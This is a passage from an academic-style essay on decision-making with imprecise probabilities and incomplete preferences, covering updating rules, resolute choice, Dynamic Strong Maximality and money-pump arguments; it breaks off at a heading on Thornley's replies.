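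(1/3 + g) / (1 + 3h).

This equals 1/3 only if g = h. A consistent agent must therefore either use some probabilities that contradict its information or treat the urn as unambiguous. Riedel and colleagues prefer the first option, which they call overselection, because an agent that knows so little about green and blue should be able to respond to the ambiguity.

They limit overselection with two further conditions. If the agent's information consists of one exact probability function, it must use that function. If the next signal will completely settle two bets, the agent must prefer whichever is better under every function that fits its information. Together with dynamic consistency, these conditions keep its selection inside the smallest rectangular set that contains the information. In the urn, the probability of red can then range only from 5/21 to 7/15, and its probability after "not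 blue" stays between 3/7 and 3/5, as it did under the original members.

Riedel and colleagues add that free information never has negative value for such an agent. This holds when the agent uses the same set with and without the signal. If it enlarges its set only when a signal is due, the ticket on red is worth 3 without the signal and 2.14 with it.

### Letting the plan decide the update

Under Hanany and Klibanoff's rules, the agent updates only some members of its credal set, without changing the original set. Under the most inclusive rule, the agent first finds the members under which its plan is still best, compared only with options that would have had the same outcome if the event had not happened. It then finds the lowest value that any of these members gives the plan after the news. Finally, it keeps every member that gives the plan at least that value.

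Suppose the urn's credal set also includes all the mixtures of its two members, so that the chance of red after "not blue" can be anything from 3/7 to 3/5. With a prize of 1, the rule gives these results:

| Version | Plan | Chance of red under the members kept | Red at worst | Green at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue loses | Red | 1/2 to 3/5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Blue wins | Green | 3/7 to 1/2 | 0.429 | 0.5 |

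The agent carries out both Ellsberg plans and remains certain that a third of the balls are red. It also keeps as much ambiguity as dynamic consistency allows. If the set is rectangular, the rule keeps every member and gives the same result as Epstein and Schneider's approach. Unlike their approach, it also works when the set is not rectangular for the signal. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends this kind of updating to several other models of ambiguity aversion, including some based on regret.

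The agent still has to remember which menu it chose from, because the menu can matter even when the plan is the same, as Hanany and Klibanoff prove. Suppose the plan pays 1 on red and 2 on green or blue, so it is worth 5/3 under every member. If the ball is not blue, the agent may trade small amounts of the payoff on green for payoff on red, or the reverse. On one menu the rate is one for one, and on the other it is 5 on green for 4 on red. Beforehand, the agent prefers not to trade on either menu, because a trade in either direction would lower the worst case.

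After "not blue", the plan pays more on green than on red, so the agent judges it by the lowest chance of green among the members it has kept. It will refuse one-for-one trades in both directions only if that chance is exactly 1/2. At the other rate, the chance must be exactly 4/9, so no single update fits both menus.

The agent can forget some of the menu. It needs to remember only the options that would have had the same payoff as the plan on the other branch, and it can ignore any of these that another such option now dominates. Hanany and Klibanoff also describe a rule that uses the menu but ignores which of several equally good options the agent chose. This can remove a lot of ambiguity, and in one of their examples it leaves the agent with a single probability function, which assigns 0.6 and 0.4 to the two remaining states.

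### Making some probabilities costly

Variational preferences replace the sharp boundary of a credal set with a cost for each probability function. The agent values an option f at

V(f) = min over p of [ E_p(f) + c(p) ],

where c(p) is never negative and is zero for at least one function. A function with a high cost affects the agent's choice only if it makes the option look very bad. The worst-case rule is the special case in which c is zero for functions in the credal set and infinite for all others. Apart from a constant, the virtual interval's corrections are costs of this kind. When blue wins and the agent learns "not blue", they amount to a cost of 0 for the green-heavy member and about 0.17 for the blue-heavy one.

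Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, ask when such an agent is dynamically consistent if it ignores branches that are no longer possible. They imagine an opponent, Nature, that chooses the probabilities to harm the agent and pays the cost. Nature can choose a function q at the start. It can also choose a cheaper function that gives the signals the same chances, and pay to change the remaining probabilities once the signal arrives. The agent is consistent exactly when the two methods cost the same. Without discounting, and with G standing for each possible signal, the condition is

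c(q) = min { c(p) : p(G) = q(G) for every G } + Σ q(G) · c_G(q_G),

where q_G is q updated on G and c_G is the cost after that signal. Maccheroni and colleagues call this the no-gain condition, because Nature gains nothing by changing its mind.

The original urn set violates the no-gain condition. Nature can choose the green-heavy member at the start and switch to the blue-heavy one after "not blue", without a penalty for either choice. Red then has an overall chance of 7/15, which Nature could not have chosen at the start. For the worst-case rule, the no-gain condition is the same as rectangularity.

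Costs that vary more smoothly can satisfy the condition without a rectangular set. In multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use for agents that distrust their own models, the cost of p is proportional to its relative entropy from a reference function q, a measure of how far p departs from q. These preferences satisfy the condition because relative entropy is exactly the sum of a part for the signal and the expected value of a part for what follows. Mean-variance preferences, a standard model in finance, violate it because they use a different measure of distance that can't be split this way.

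Multiplier preferences do not bring back the Ellsberg choices, though. If θ is the factor that multiplies the relative entropy, the value of an option is

V(f) = −θ log E_q[ exp(−f/θ) ].

This rule ranks bets on the urn exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with probability function q and utility −exp(−f/θ) would. More generally, Hanany and Klibanoff point out that variational models that satisfy the no-gain condition imply backward induction, so they cannot produce the Ellsberg choices when the signal is "blue or not".

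Other models face similar limits. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) study agents that work backwards through choices about consumption over time. If better outcomes make a plan better, which is a standard assumption, these agents' aversion to ambiguity cannot change when all their prospects improve by the same amount of utility. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024) consider agents that weigh the members against one another instead of looking only at the worst. They find a condition resembling rectangularity, but only a narrow range of cases satisfies it.

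### Planning around the reversal

An agent can also update every member and plan from the start for its later switch to red. The economist Robert Strotz proposed this policy in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. He wrote that a consistent planner chooses "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, applies the policy to an Ellsberg urn. In the report's urn, suppose the agent can wait to hear whether the ball is blue and then bet 18 on red or green. Alternatively, it can settle now for a sure 9 if the ball is red or green. If the ball is blue, it receives the same amount whatever it chose. The worst cases at the start are:

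| Plan | Blue pays 18 | Blue pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Settle now | 11 | 5 |
| Wait, then bet on red | 10 | 6 |
| Wait, then bet on green | 12 | 4 |

If blue pays 18, a naive agent waits because it intends to bet on green. It then bets on red, even though the plan to wait and bet on red was worth only 10. A consistent planner knows that it would bet on red if it waited, so it takes 11 instead. If blue pays nothing, it waits and bets on red as planned.

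Many economists interpret this policy as a game between an agent's present and future selves. Siniscalchi shows that the agent's preferences at the start are enough, provided that they rank whole decision trees. When blue pays 18, the agent prefers a tree where it can only wait and bet on green to one where it can only wait and bet on red. But it is indifferent between the red-only tree and a tree that offers both bets. Since the agent prefers green now but sees no value in adding it to the red-only tree, it must expect to reject green later.

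Ties need a separate rule. If the agent will be indifferent between two later options, Siniscalchi assumes that it can carry out whichever one it prefers at the start. If the rule instead required options that tie later to tie now, then under mild conditions the agent could replace every later bet with a sure payment of equal value and work backwards. This would impose the sure-thing principle and rule out the Ellsberg choices.

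### Is it irrational to refuse free information?

A consistent planner may pay to avoid free information, like the agent that would pay 1 to fix its bet on green before hearing whether the ball is blue. That agent would have been 1 better off, whatever the colour of the ball, if it had waited and bet on green without paying. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, gives a similar example using a rule that adds an option's best and worst outcomes. Jaffray regards avoiding such strictly dominated plans as an undisputed requirement of rationality. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump for ambiguity-averse agents also relies on an agent's willingness to avoid information.

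Siniscalchi replies that the planner is making a sensible trade-off between information and commitment. If it hears the signal, it loses the ability to bind itself to a bet on green. The example that Siniscalchi uses can be put in terms of two doors, one of which hides a prize of 100. A signal points to one of the doors. The credal set consists of two members and their mixtures:

| Signal points | Prize is | First member | Second member |
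|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.8 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | Left | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.8 |

The signal is correct with probability 0.8 under every member, so following it is worth 80. Without the signal, the agent picks a door blindly, which is worth 10 at worst. Suppose the agent sees the signal point left and updates every member. Under the second member, the signal points left only by mistake, so the prize is certainly on the right. The left door is therefore worth 0 at worst and the right door about 11, so the agent goes right. By the same reasoning, it goes left when the signal points right.

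At the start, a plan to go against the signal is worth 20. The signal is therefore worth 70 to an agent that can commit to following it, but only 10 to one that cannot. Even without commitment, the signal helps here, but in other cases an agent that cannot commit would pay not to hear it. Siniscalchi points out that hearing the signal replaces the agent's effective options instead of adding to them, so there is no general reason to expect the agent to be better off.

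This explains why a planner that expects to switch would refuse information, but it is a weaker defence of the switch itself. The agent is free to follow the signal, and the commitment problem arises only because it updates each member and forgets the other branch. With the exact rule from the previous section, the agent would remember that following the signal was worth 80 under both members, and would follow it. A defender of consistent planning has to argue that separability matters enough to justify accepting 20 instead of 80.

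Hill (2020) argues that the conflict rests on a mistaken definition of dynamic consistency. According to Riedel and colleagues, Hill proposes that an agent should be consistent across the contingencies it has in mind, which may differ from the branches of the tree a theorist draws. On this view, an agent may refuse information only if accepting it would interfere with other information it had expected to receive. This is most persuasive when the signal comes as a surprise, because the agent's plan did not account for it. It helps less with the urn, where the agent knows from the start that it will hear whether the ball is blue.

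## Can it choose whole plans instead of single options?

An agent that knows which choices lie ahead can compare whole plans at the start, and then use its plan to settle the choices that its preferences leave open. Elga's two bets show what this could achieve. The first loses 10 if a proposition H is true and wins 15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The agent cares only about money and thinks that the probability of H is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8. It knows that it will receive both offers, one after the other, and that it will learn nothing about H in between. Its four plans have these expected values:

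| Plan | If H has probability 0.1 | If H has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only the first | 12.5 | −5 |
| Accept only the second | −7.5 | 10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets is better than refusing both under every member of the credal set. Every other pair of plans is incomparable.

### Elga's case against each kind of rule

Elga argues that no acceptable rule for imprecise probabilities can stop the agent from refusing both bets. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) reconstructs the argument as a search through three kinds of rule.

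Under a strict rule, the agent uses a fixed formula to select one member of the credal set and then uses that member in every choice. Such an agent never refuses both bets, but Elga rejects the rule because the imprecision then plays no role in the agent's choices.

A permissive rule applies E-admissibility to each bet separately. It permits the agent to refuse the first bet, because refusing is best when the probability of H is above 0.6. It also permits the agent to refuse the second, because refusing is best when the probability is below 0.4. One could reply that being permitted to do each of two things doesn't mean being permitted to do both. For example, either parent may go out for the evening even though they cannot both leave the children.

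A planning rule builds on this reply by requiring each choice to continue a plan that is best under at least one member. An agent that has refused the first bet must therefore accept the second. Elga objects by comparing this agent with one that is offered only the second bet. Accepting that bet has the same consequences for both agents in every respect they care about, yet the rule requires only the first agent to accept it, which violates separability. Sud says the first agent would be engaged in a kind of "sunk cost" reasoning.

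Separability also blocks the reply about the parents. If an agent may refuse the second bet when it was never offered the first, it may also refuse the second bet after refusing the first.

Elga also considers two variants of planning. In the first, the agent narrows its credal set after acting on the first bet, but it would then be changing its beliefs without new evidence. In the second, refusing both bets counts as irrational even though neither refusal does on its own, but the agent would then have no guidance when making either choice.

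### Looking only forward

Most of Elga's critics reject one of these requirements. Sud accepts them all and argues that a rule can meet them. Separability prevents the first decision from affecting the second, but the agent can still consider the second decision when making the first.

Sud's rule, called Forward Looking, is for an agent that knows the whole series of offers. A series of present and future actions is admissible if it is best under at least one member of the credal set. The agent may take an action if it meets two conditions:

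- The action belongs to some admissible series that begins now.
- The action is not "sequence-dominated". It is sequence-dominated if the agent could follow it with permissible actions and complete an inadmissible series, while some other action would lead to an admissible series whatever permissible actions followed.

When Elga's second bet is offered, the agent has no later choices to plan for, so it may accept or refuse. It can foresee this when it considers the first bet. If it refuses the first bet, it may also refuse the second, and refusing both is the only inadmissible series. If it accepts the first bet, it will end up with both bets or the first alone, and either is admissible. It must therefore accept the first bet. Sud compares this to the advice in game theory to avoid weakly dominated strategies, with the agent's later self as the other player.

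Sud proves that the rule works for any series of two-option choices in which every option is a bet on the same proposition, H. Each choice has a tie point, the probability of H at which its two options are equally good. Working backwards from the last choice whose tie point lies inside the agent's range, one can show that every permissible action is best under the member at that tie point, so the whole series is too. With Elga's bets, the last tie point is 0.4, where the first bet is worth 5, so the agent must accept it. If the offers came in the opposite order, the last tie point would be 0.6, and the agent would have to accept the other bet. In series like these, the agent bets as if it had adopted one member, and the order of the offers determines which one. Sud reports that some people object to this dependence on order, but does not share the worry.

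The rule has other odd results. It requires the agent to accept the first bet even if it is certain that it will accept the second, even though refusing the first would then be safe. Now suppose the agent's twin, who has the same beliefs and cares only about the agent's money, will decide on the second bet for it. The agent may then refuse the first bet, although the possible consequences are the same. Sud answers that our judgements of rationality do seem to depend on whether the same person makes both choices.

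A game show causes more serious trouble. A contestant opens door 1, 2 or 3, and then door 4, 5 or 6, and receives the sum of the two payoffs. The probability of H can be anything from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the total if H is true, followed by the total if it is false:

| | Door 4 (4, −4) | Door 5 (−4, 4) | Door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Door 1** (9, 5) | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| **Door 2** (5, 10) | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
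| **Door 3** (8, 7) | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

In the second round, each door is best under some member, so the contestant may open any of them. But doors 1 and 5 together pay less than doors 2 and 6, whether or not H is true. Likewise, doors 2 and 4 pay less than doors 3 and 6, and doors 3 and 5 pay less than doors 2 and 6. So whichever door the contestant opens first, they may complete a bad plan.

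Sud concludes that Forward Looking works only in a limited range of cases and that the game show repairs Elga's argument. Seamus Bradley suggested a simpler example to Sud, in which an agent must add a small bonus to one of two incomparable bets and then choose between them. No choice at the first step ensures that the agent will take the bet with the bonus.

### Remembering what one turned down

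The contestant could avoid these losses by remembering which door they opened first. After door 1, for example, they should not open door 5. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a general version called the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In a reply to *Why Not Subagents*, Thornley argues that an agent with gaps can use this rule to avoid dominated strategies. *Why Not Subagents* had considered only a short-sighted agent, which refuses any trade that looks like a loss under at least one of its utility functions.

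In the urn chain, the agent may swap 18 on green for 15 on red, because it has not turned anything down yet. When the trader then offers 15 on green, the rule forbids the swap, because that bet is worse than the 18 on green it gave up. The agent keeps 15 on red without having to prefer it to 15 on green.

Whether the Caprice Rule forbids refusing both of Elga's bets depends on what counts as an option the agent has turned down. If refusing the first bet counts as turning down only that bet, the rule permits the agent to refuse the second as well, because the resulting 0 is incomparable with the first bet alone. The rule forbids the second refusal only if the agent has also turned down the plan of accepting both, which was worth 5. A similar problem arises when an agent holds 15 on green and could swap it for 15 on red and then swap that for 18 on green. If the agent keeps its bet at the first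 offer, it has not previously turned down anything better, so it can see the mistake only by looking ahead and comparing plans. The Caprice Rule therefore protects the agent fully only if the options are whole plans.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends a different rule under the same name. Sud describes E-admissibility as the version of Weatherson's rule for a single choice. So Weatherson's rule requires the agent's choices, taken together, to be best under one member of the credal set, while Thornley's requires only that the agent not prefer something it has turned down. The two rules give different results in the game show. Doors 3 and 4 together pay 12 if H is true and 3 if it is false. No other pair of doors is better under every member, so Thornley's rule allows this plan. But doors 1 and 4 are better if the probability of H is above 2/3, and doors 1 and 6 are better if it is below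 0.8. These ranges cover every probability, so doors 3 and 4 are not best under any member, and Weatherson's rule excludes them. The two rules differ over plans in the same way that maximality and E-admissibility differ over single options.

### Resolute choice

The most direct way to use the past is to adopt a plan and keep to it. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this policy, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that an agent can always follow an undominated strategy by keeping to the one it judged best at the start. A strategy is undominated if no other available strategy does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case.

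The same work describes two less demanding aims, which are to be immune to money pumps and never have to pay to avoid information. A resolute agent has no reason to avoid free information, because hearing it early gives the agent more strategies to choose from. The agent can let its later decisions depend on the information, or ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can have to act against its current ranking in order to be resolute. In the version of the urn example where blue also wins, the agent has to carry out its plan to bet on green even though it ranks red higher after learning that the ball isn't blue.

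An agent whose preferences come from unanimity never faces this conflict, provided that every member gives a positive probability to what the agent learns. Suppose the agent learns E and now prefers g to f. Consider two plans that differ only in choosing g or f after E. Under every member, the plan with g was already better at the start, by g's advantage over f given E multiplied by the probability of E. So if no other plan was better than the agent's plan at the start, following that plan never requires the agent to choose an option it later disprefers. Being resolute therefore only settles the choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

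This makes resolute choice much easier to accept for agents with gaps, but it does not answer the objection from separability. Gustafsson argues against resolute choice in a section of *Money-Pump Arguments*.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns these ideas into a precise rule. It responds to the claim that gaps in preferences lead to dominated strategies. Thornley relies on such gaps in a proposal for AI systems that people can shut down.

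Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), does not require transitive preferences. It builds on an argument by Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, that transitivity is too demanding when some options are incomparable. Bradley imagines a teacher who knows only a range for each student's marks:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
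| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better in a subject only if the two students' ranges do not overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, because she is clearly better at maths and their ranges for English overlap. Bob ties with Carol, because each is clearly better in one subject. The teacher does not rank Ann and Carol against each other, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may do so but does not have to.

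Suzumura consistency is weaker because it forbids only loops of "at least as good as" judgements that contain a strict preference. The teacher's ranking has no such loop. Bradley cites the economist Kotaro Suzumura's proof that preferences have a completion exactly when they are Suzumura-consistent.

Under strong maximality, the agent may choose an option if it does not prefer anything on the menu to that option or to any option connected to it by a chain of indifferences within the menu. Maximality would let the teacher choose Ann or Carol for a prize, but strong maximality allows only Ann, because the teacher is indifferent between Carol and Bob and prefers Ann to Bob. Bradley proves that, with finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves at least one permissible choice exactly when preferences are Suzumura-consistent.

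DSM applies strong maximality to plans. At any point in a series of choices, a plan is permissible if:

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was previously more choiceworthy.

One plan was previously more choiceworthy than another if, at some earlier point, it was strongly maximal and the other was not. The article's summary refers instead to plans that another available plan "strictly dominated" earlier. Taken literally, that wording would not stop the urn chain, because 15 on red has never been better than 15 on green under both members. The definition stops the chain because 15 on red was a permissible aim at the start and 15 on green was not, since 18 on green was better. At the second offer, both bets meet condition (a), but condition (b) excludes 15 on green.

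DSM and the Caprice Rule permit the same choices here, but they can differ after the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the agent has given up 18 on green and can now have only 15 or 14 on green. Both are worse than the bet it gave up, so the Caprice Rule forbids both. DSM permits 15 on green, the only remaining bet that meets condition (a). Condition (b) is used only to select among plans that are acceptable now, so DSM never requires the agent to act against its preferences or leaves it without a permissible choice.

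Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection against money pumps. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never require it to accept a sure loss, so no forcing money pump works against it. It is opportunistic if it also avoids non-forcing pumps, which means it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit this. Every opportunistic agent is unexploitable, but an agent that picks between incomparable bets case by case can be unexploitable without being opportunistic, because its preferences permit it to end up with 15 on green but don't require it to.

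Petersen's related paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it characterises the most permissive preference-based rule of a certain kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences.

### Petersen's six propositions

The propositions cover agents that approach a series of choices in different ways. A myopic agent considers only the current choice. A naive agent picks the plan that now seems best without asking whether it will follow through, and a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices by working backwards. All of these agents have Suzumura-consistent preferences.

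| Proposition | Agent and rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, with strong maximality | Certainty | Unexploitable |
| 2 | Naive, with DSM | Certainty | Permissible plans stay permissible, and no others become so |
| 3 | Naive, with DSM | Chance events that do not depend on the plan | The same |
| 4 | Sophisticated, with strong maximality | Series of choices in general | May fail to be opportunistic |
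| 5 | Sophisticated, with DSM | Certainty | Reaches a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with DSM | Chance events in general | Permissible plans stay permissible, and no others become so |

"Certainty" means that the agent knows its decision tree and that no chance event occurs between its choices, though it may still end up with a bet.

Proposition 1 follows almost immediately from Suzumura consistency. A forcing pump would have to lead the agent through a series of strict preferences and back to something worse than it started with. Suzumura consistency excludes such a loop, so the agent can avoid forcing pumps without any foresight.

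The proof of Proposition 2 is short and shows why the rule needs both conditions. Suppose the agent begins with a set S of strongly maximal plans, picks one of them, f, and takes its first step. Some plans are now unavailable. Removing options from a menu cannot make a strongly maximal option unacceptable, because it adds no rivals and no links, so f still meets condition (a). It also meets condition (b), because f was in S and so no other plan can have been more choiceworthy. Now take any plan g that is still available but was not in S. It may have become strongly maximal because its rivals are gone, but condition (b) excludes it, because f is still available and was choiceworthy when g was not. The agent can therefore switch plans as often as it likes, but only between plans that were in S from the start.

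The agent can thus reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others, which makes it opportunistic. It also avoids the problem in Gustafsson's two doors, where it risked taking a bet worse than one behind the other door. It must now take red if it picks the door with 15 on green and 15 on red, and green if it picks the door with 18 on green and 14 on red.

Proposition 3 adds chance events and needs three further assumptions. First, the agent values a plan by averaging the values of its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities, and prefers one plan to another if this average is higher under all its utility functions. Second, its preferences between the same plans do not change over time. Third, the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

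Sequential Transparent Newcomb violates the third assumption. In such problems, a predictor is more likely to fill a transparent box if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. Planning to take both prizes therefore makes a full box less likely. Once a naive agent sees a full box, it no longer takes this into account, so it may abandon the plan it judged best. Petersen points out that naive agents with complete preferences have the same difficulty.

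Sophisticated agents face a different problem. To use backward induction, they must predict each of their later choices, and they may be unable to do so where options tie or are incomparable. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested splitting the decision problem into cases, one for each option the agent might take at such a point. In each case, the agent assumes it will take that option and solves the rest of the problem. It then compares the solutions.

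Proposition 4 shows that this is not enough if the agent uses strong maximality by itself, because adding an option can change which incomparable options are permissible. When only 15 on red and 15 on green are available, both are permissible. Adding 18 on green rules out 15 on green but not 15 on red. An agent that works backwards compares only the options at each later point, so it can miss that 15 on green is ruled out. DSM adds the missing comparison, and Proposition 5 shows that the agent then reaches a strongly maximal outcome.

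Proposition 6 extends the result to chance events without assuming that their probabilities are independent of the plan, so it applies even to Sequential Transparent Newcomb. The assumption is unnecessary because a sophisticated agent considers only the plans that it would carry out. Its choices are consistent with one another, but it may have to give up a better plan because it would not follow through on it.

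There is no proposition for resolute agents, because the result is immediate. They never depart from a plan that was permissible at the start.

### Extending the results to credal sets

Petersen assumes precise beliefs. The agent has a single probability function, and the gaps in its preferences come from its set of utility functions. Petersen's propositions about choice under certainty still apply to the urn chain, because they depend only on the agent's preferences among final outcomes, and the bets can be treated as those outcomes. They do not apply to an agent that has a credal set and learns something between its choices.

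Siniscalchi's example, in which a signal points to one of two doors and one door hides a prize, helps to show what an extension would need. The agent has four plans:

| Plan | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal | 80 | 80 |
| Always go left | 90 | 10 |
| Always go right | 10 | 90 |
| Go against the signal | 20 | 20 |

Only the last plan is worse than another under both members. But if the signal points left, the probability that the prize is on the left is 8/9 under the first member and 0 under the second, so the two doors are incomparable. They are also incomparable if the signal points right. If the agent decides separately for each signal, it may be disposed to go against the signal in both cases.

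To exclude this, condition (b) has to compare complete plans, including what the agent would have done if the signal had pointed the other way. If the agent would have gone left after a signal to the right, it must also go left after a signal to the left. If it would have gone right, it may go either way. Agents with precise beliefs and several utility functions also need to remember what they would have done, because their choices after different chance events can also combine into a bad plan.

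Statisticians have studied the same difficulty under the name "subtree perfectness". A rule is subtree perfect if solving one part of a decision tree in isolation gives the same answer as solving the whole tree and then looking at that part. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) credits Rabinowicz with pointing out the link between this property and separability. According to *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012), maximality is subtree perfect only in special cases, but some methods of backward induction still work for it.

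*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) proves the step that such a method relies on. If the agent would prefer another option to f after an event, then any plan that includes f after that event is worse than the same plan with the other option in its place. The agent can work backwards, discard any option when it prefers another available one, combine the remaining options into plans, and apply maximality again to those plans. In the example of the two doors, comparing the single options removes nothing, but comparing the plans removes the plan of going against the signal. The result extends to E-admissibility, which amounts to applying maximality separately under each probability function in the agent's set and allowing every option that is maximal under at least one of them.

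Extending DSM would thus require the agent to compare complete plans, and every member of the credal set to give positive probability to anything the agent might learn. With these provisions, the proof of Proposition 2 carries over to unanimity over the set, but not to the worst-case rule. Under that rule, an agent who learned "not blue" would now prefer red, so the plan to bet on green would fail condition (a).

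### What planning costs

The agent has to know its decision tree, because the protection covers only the offers it has considered. If it holds 15 on green and does not know that a bet on red could later lead to 18 on green, DSM lets it keep what it has. Sud makes a similar point that an agent that refuses both of Elga's bets, without having known that the second was coming, has missed a sure 5 but has not been irrational. An agent with complete preferences can also miss opportunities it did not foresee.

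Whether DSM permits a trade also depends on where the plan starts. Someone who has just received 15 on red as a gift may swap it for 15 on green, while someone who gave up 18 on green to get it may not. If the second person forgets the first trade, or treats the second offer as the start of a new problem, both bets become permissible and the money pump works again. DSM therefore needs a starting point, and a trader could profit from an agent that reset it too often.

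The number of plans grows quickly. Suppose an agent will see one of ten signals, choose between two options, see another of ten signals, and choose between two options again. A full plan specifies the first choice for each of the ten signals and the second for each of the 100 pairs of signals, so there are 2¹¹⁰ plans, or about 10³³. An expected-utility maximiser can work backwards and settle each of these 110 choices separately. An agent with gaps can discard some options by working backwards, but it must keep all the incomparable ones and compare their combinations. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* similarly concludes that, in its own method, working backwards can at best be an auxiliary tool once separability fails.

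Finally, DSM may permit very many plans. In 2025, several essays about doing good under deep uncertainty linked to Petersen's article. One of them, *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues against precise Bayesianism, and another argues that intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified. If these essays are right, someone trying to improve the distant future may have to use a very wide credal set.

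Suppose such a person will choose between charities A and B every year for ten years. A does 1 more unit of good than B in the short run. Its long-run effects are better than B's by 100 units a year under one member, and worse by 100 under another. Compared with always choosing B, choosing A in k of the ten years is worth 101k units more under the first member and 99k less under the second. Increasing k therefore improves the outcome under one member and worsens it under the other, so DSM permits all 1,024 possible sequences. DSM would still forbid the donor to pay a fee to move money from one charity to the other and back again, but it does not help them decide which charity to support.

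## Does such an agent end up with complete preferences?

Suppose an agent that follows DSM swaps 18 on green for 15 on red and then refuses 15 on green. An observer who saw only the refusal would think the agent prefers the bet on red. The more choices the agent makes, the more earlier options it must consider, so a rule that stops money pumps might gradually give it a complete ordering. Petersen uses the term "trammelling" for the way repeated choice shrinks the set of options the agent may take. According to a related argument, an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better by its own standards if it filled them before it began to trade. If either argument is right, the gaps are temporary and the agent ends up as an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

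### A contract over pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell make the second argument in *Why Not Subagents*. They imagine sharing a pizza and give each topping a utility:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with one pizza and get a few chances to trade it for another. They trade only if both prefer the new pizza, so each has a veto. Together they act like a single agent who prefers one pizza to another only when both of them do. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is incomparable with each of these. John vetoes any trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any trade of anchovy for pepperoni. Starting with mushroom, they can therefore end up keeping it when two trades would have brought them pepperoni. This is the single-sweetening money pump again,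 where mushroom corresponds to 15 on green, anchovy to 15 on red and pepperoni to 18 on green.

Before any offers arrive, John and David sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first trade and David gives up his on the second. They now rank all the toppings: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract can be a bad deal for one of them. Suppose they expect one offer on each of 100 evenings. On 20 evenings they will have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 80 they will have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The expected results are:

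| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's total | John's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20 | 80 | 0 | 260 | 120 |
| Both give them up | 0 | 20 | 80 | 220 | 260 |
| John gives his up; David does so with probability 1/4 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 280 | 140 |

David would reject the second agreement, so Wentworth and Lorell use a single random draw at the signing to decide who gives up a veto. They choose the probabilities so that the expected number of anchovy evenings stays the same. On average, the only change is that 20 evenings move from mushroom to pepperoni, and both parties gain.

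The same method works for any options A, A+ and B if A+ is better than A and B is incomparable with both, which is the pattern the small-improvement test looks for. The agent adds a preference for B over A with one probability and a preference for A+ over B with another. If setting both probabilities to 1 would make B more likely than before, the agent lowers the first. If setting both to 1 would make B less likely, the agent lowers the second. In each case it stops when B is as likely as it was originally, and some of the probability of A has moved to A+.

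If no such trio exists, any two options that are each unranked against a third are also unranked against each other. The agent can then sort its options into tiers, treat those within a tier as equally good, and give each tier a utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to commit to new preferences until it maximises a utility function.

On any given evening, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and the pair prefers neither change. The contract is an improvement only if the agent compares its overall chances of each outcome with and without it. Francis and Gustafsson defend a principle of this kind, Stochastic Dominance, in their argument about Hare's boxes. Bales and colleagues reject what the principle implies in that case. An agent whose preferences come from unanimity has to accept the principle,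 because the contract raises expected utility for every member.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weak points. John and David ignore future offers when they trade but plan for them when they sign. This makes most sense if a designer, or evolution, settles a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. John and David also need to agree on how often each offer will come, but the members of a credal set disagree about probabilities by definition. The green-heavy and blue-heavy members could still sign if they disagreed only about the urn, but perhaps not if they also disagreed about how likely the offers were.

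### Thornley's replies

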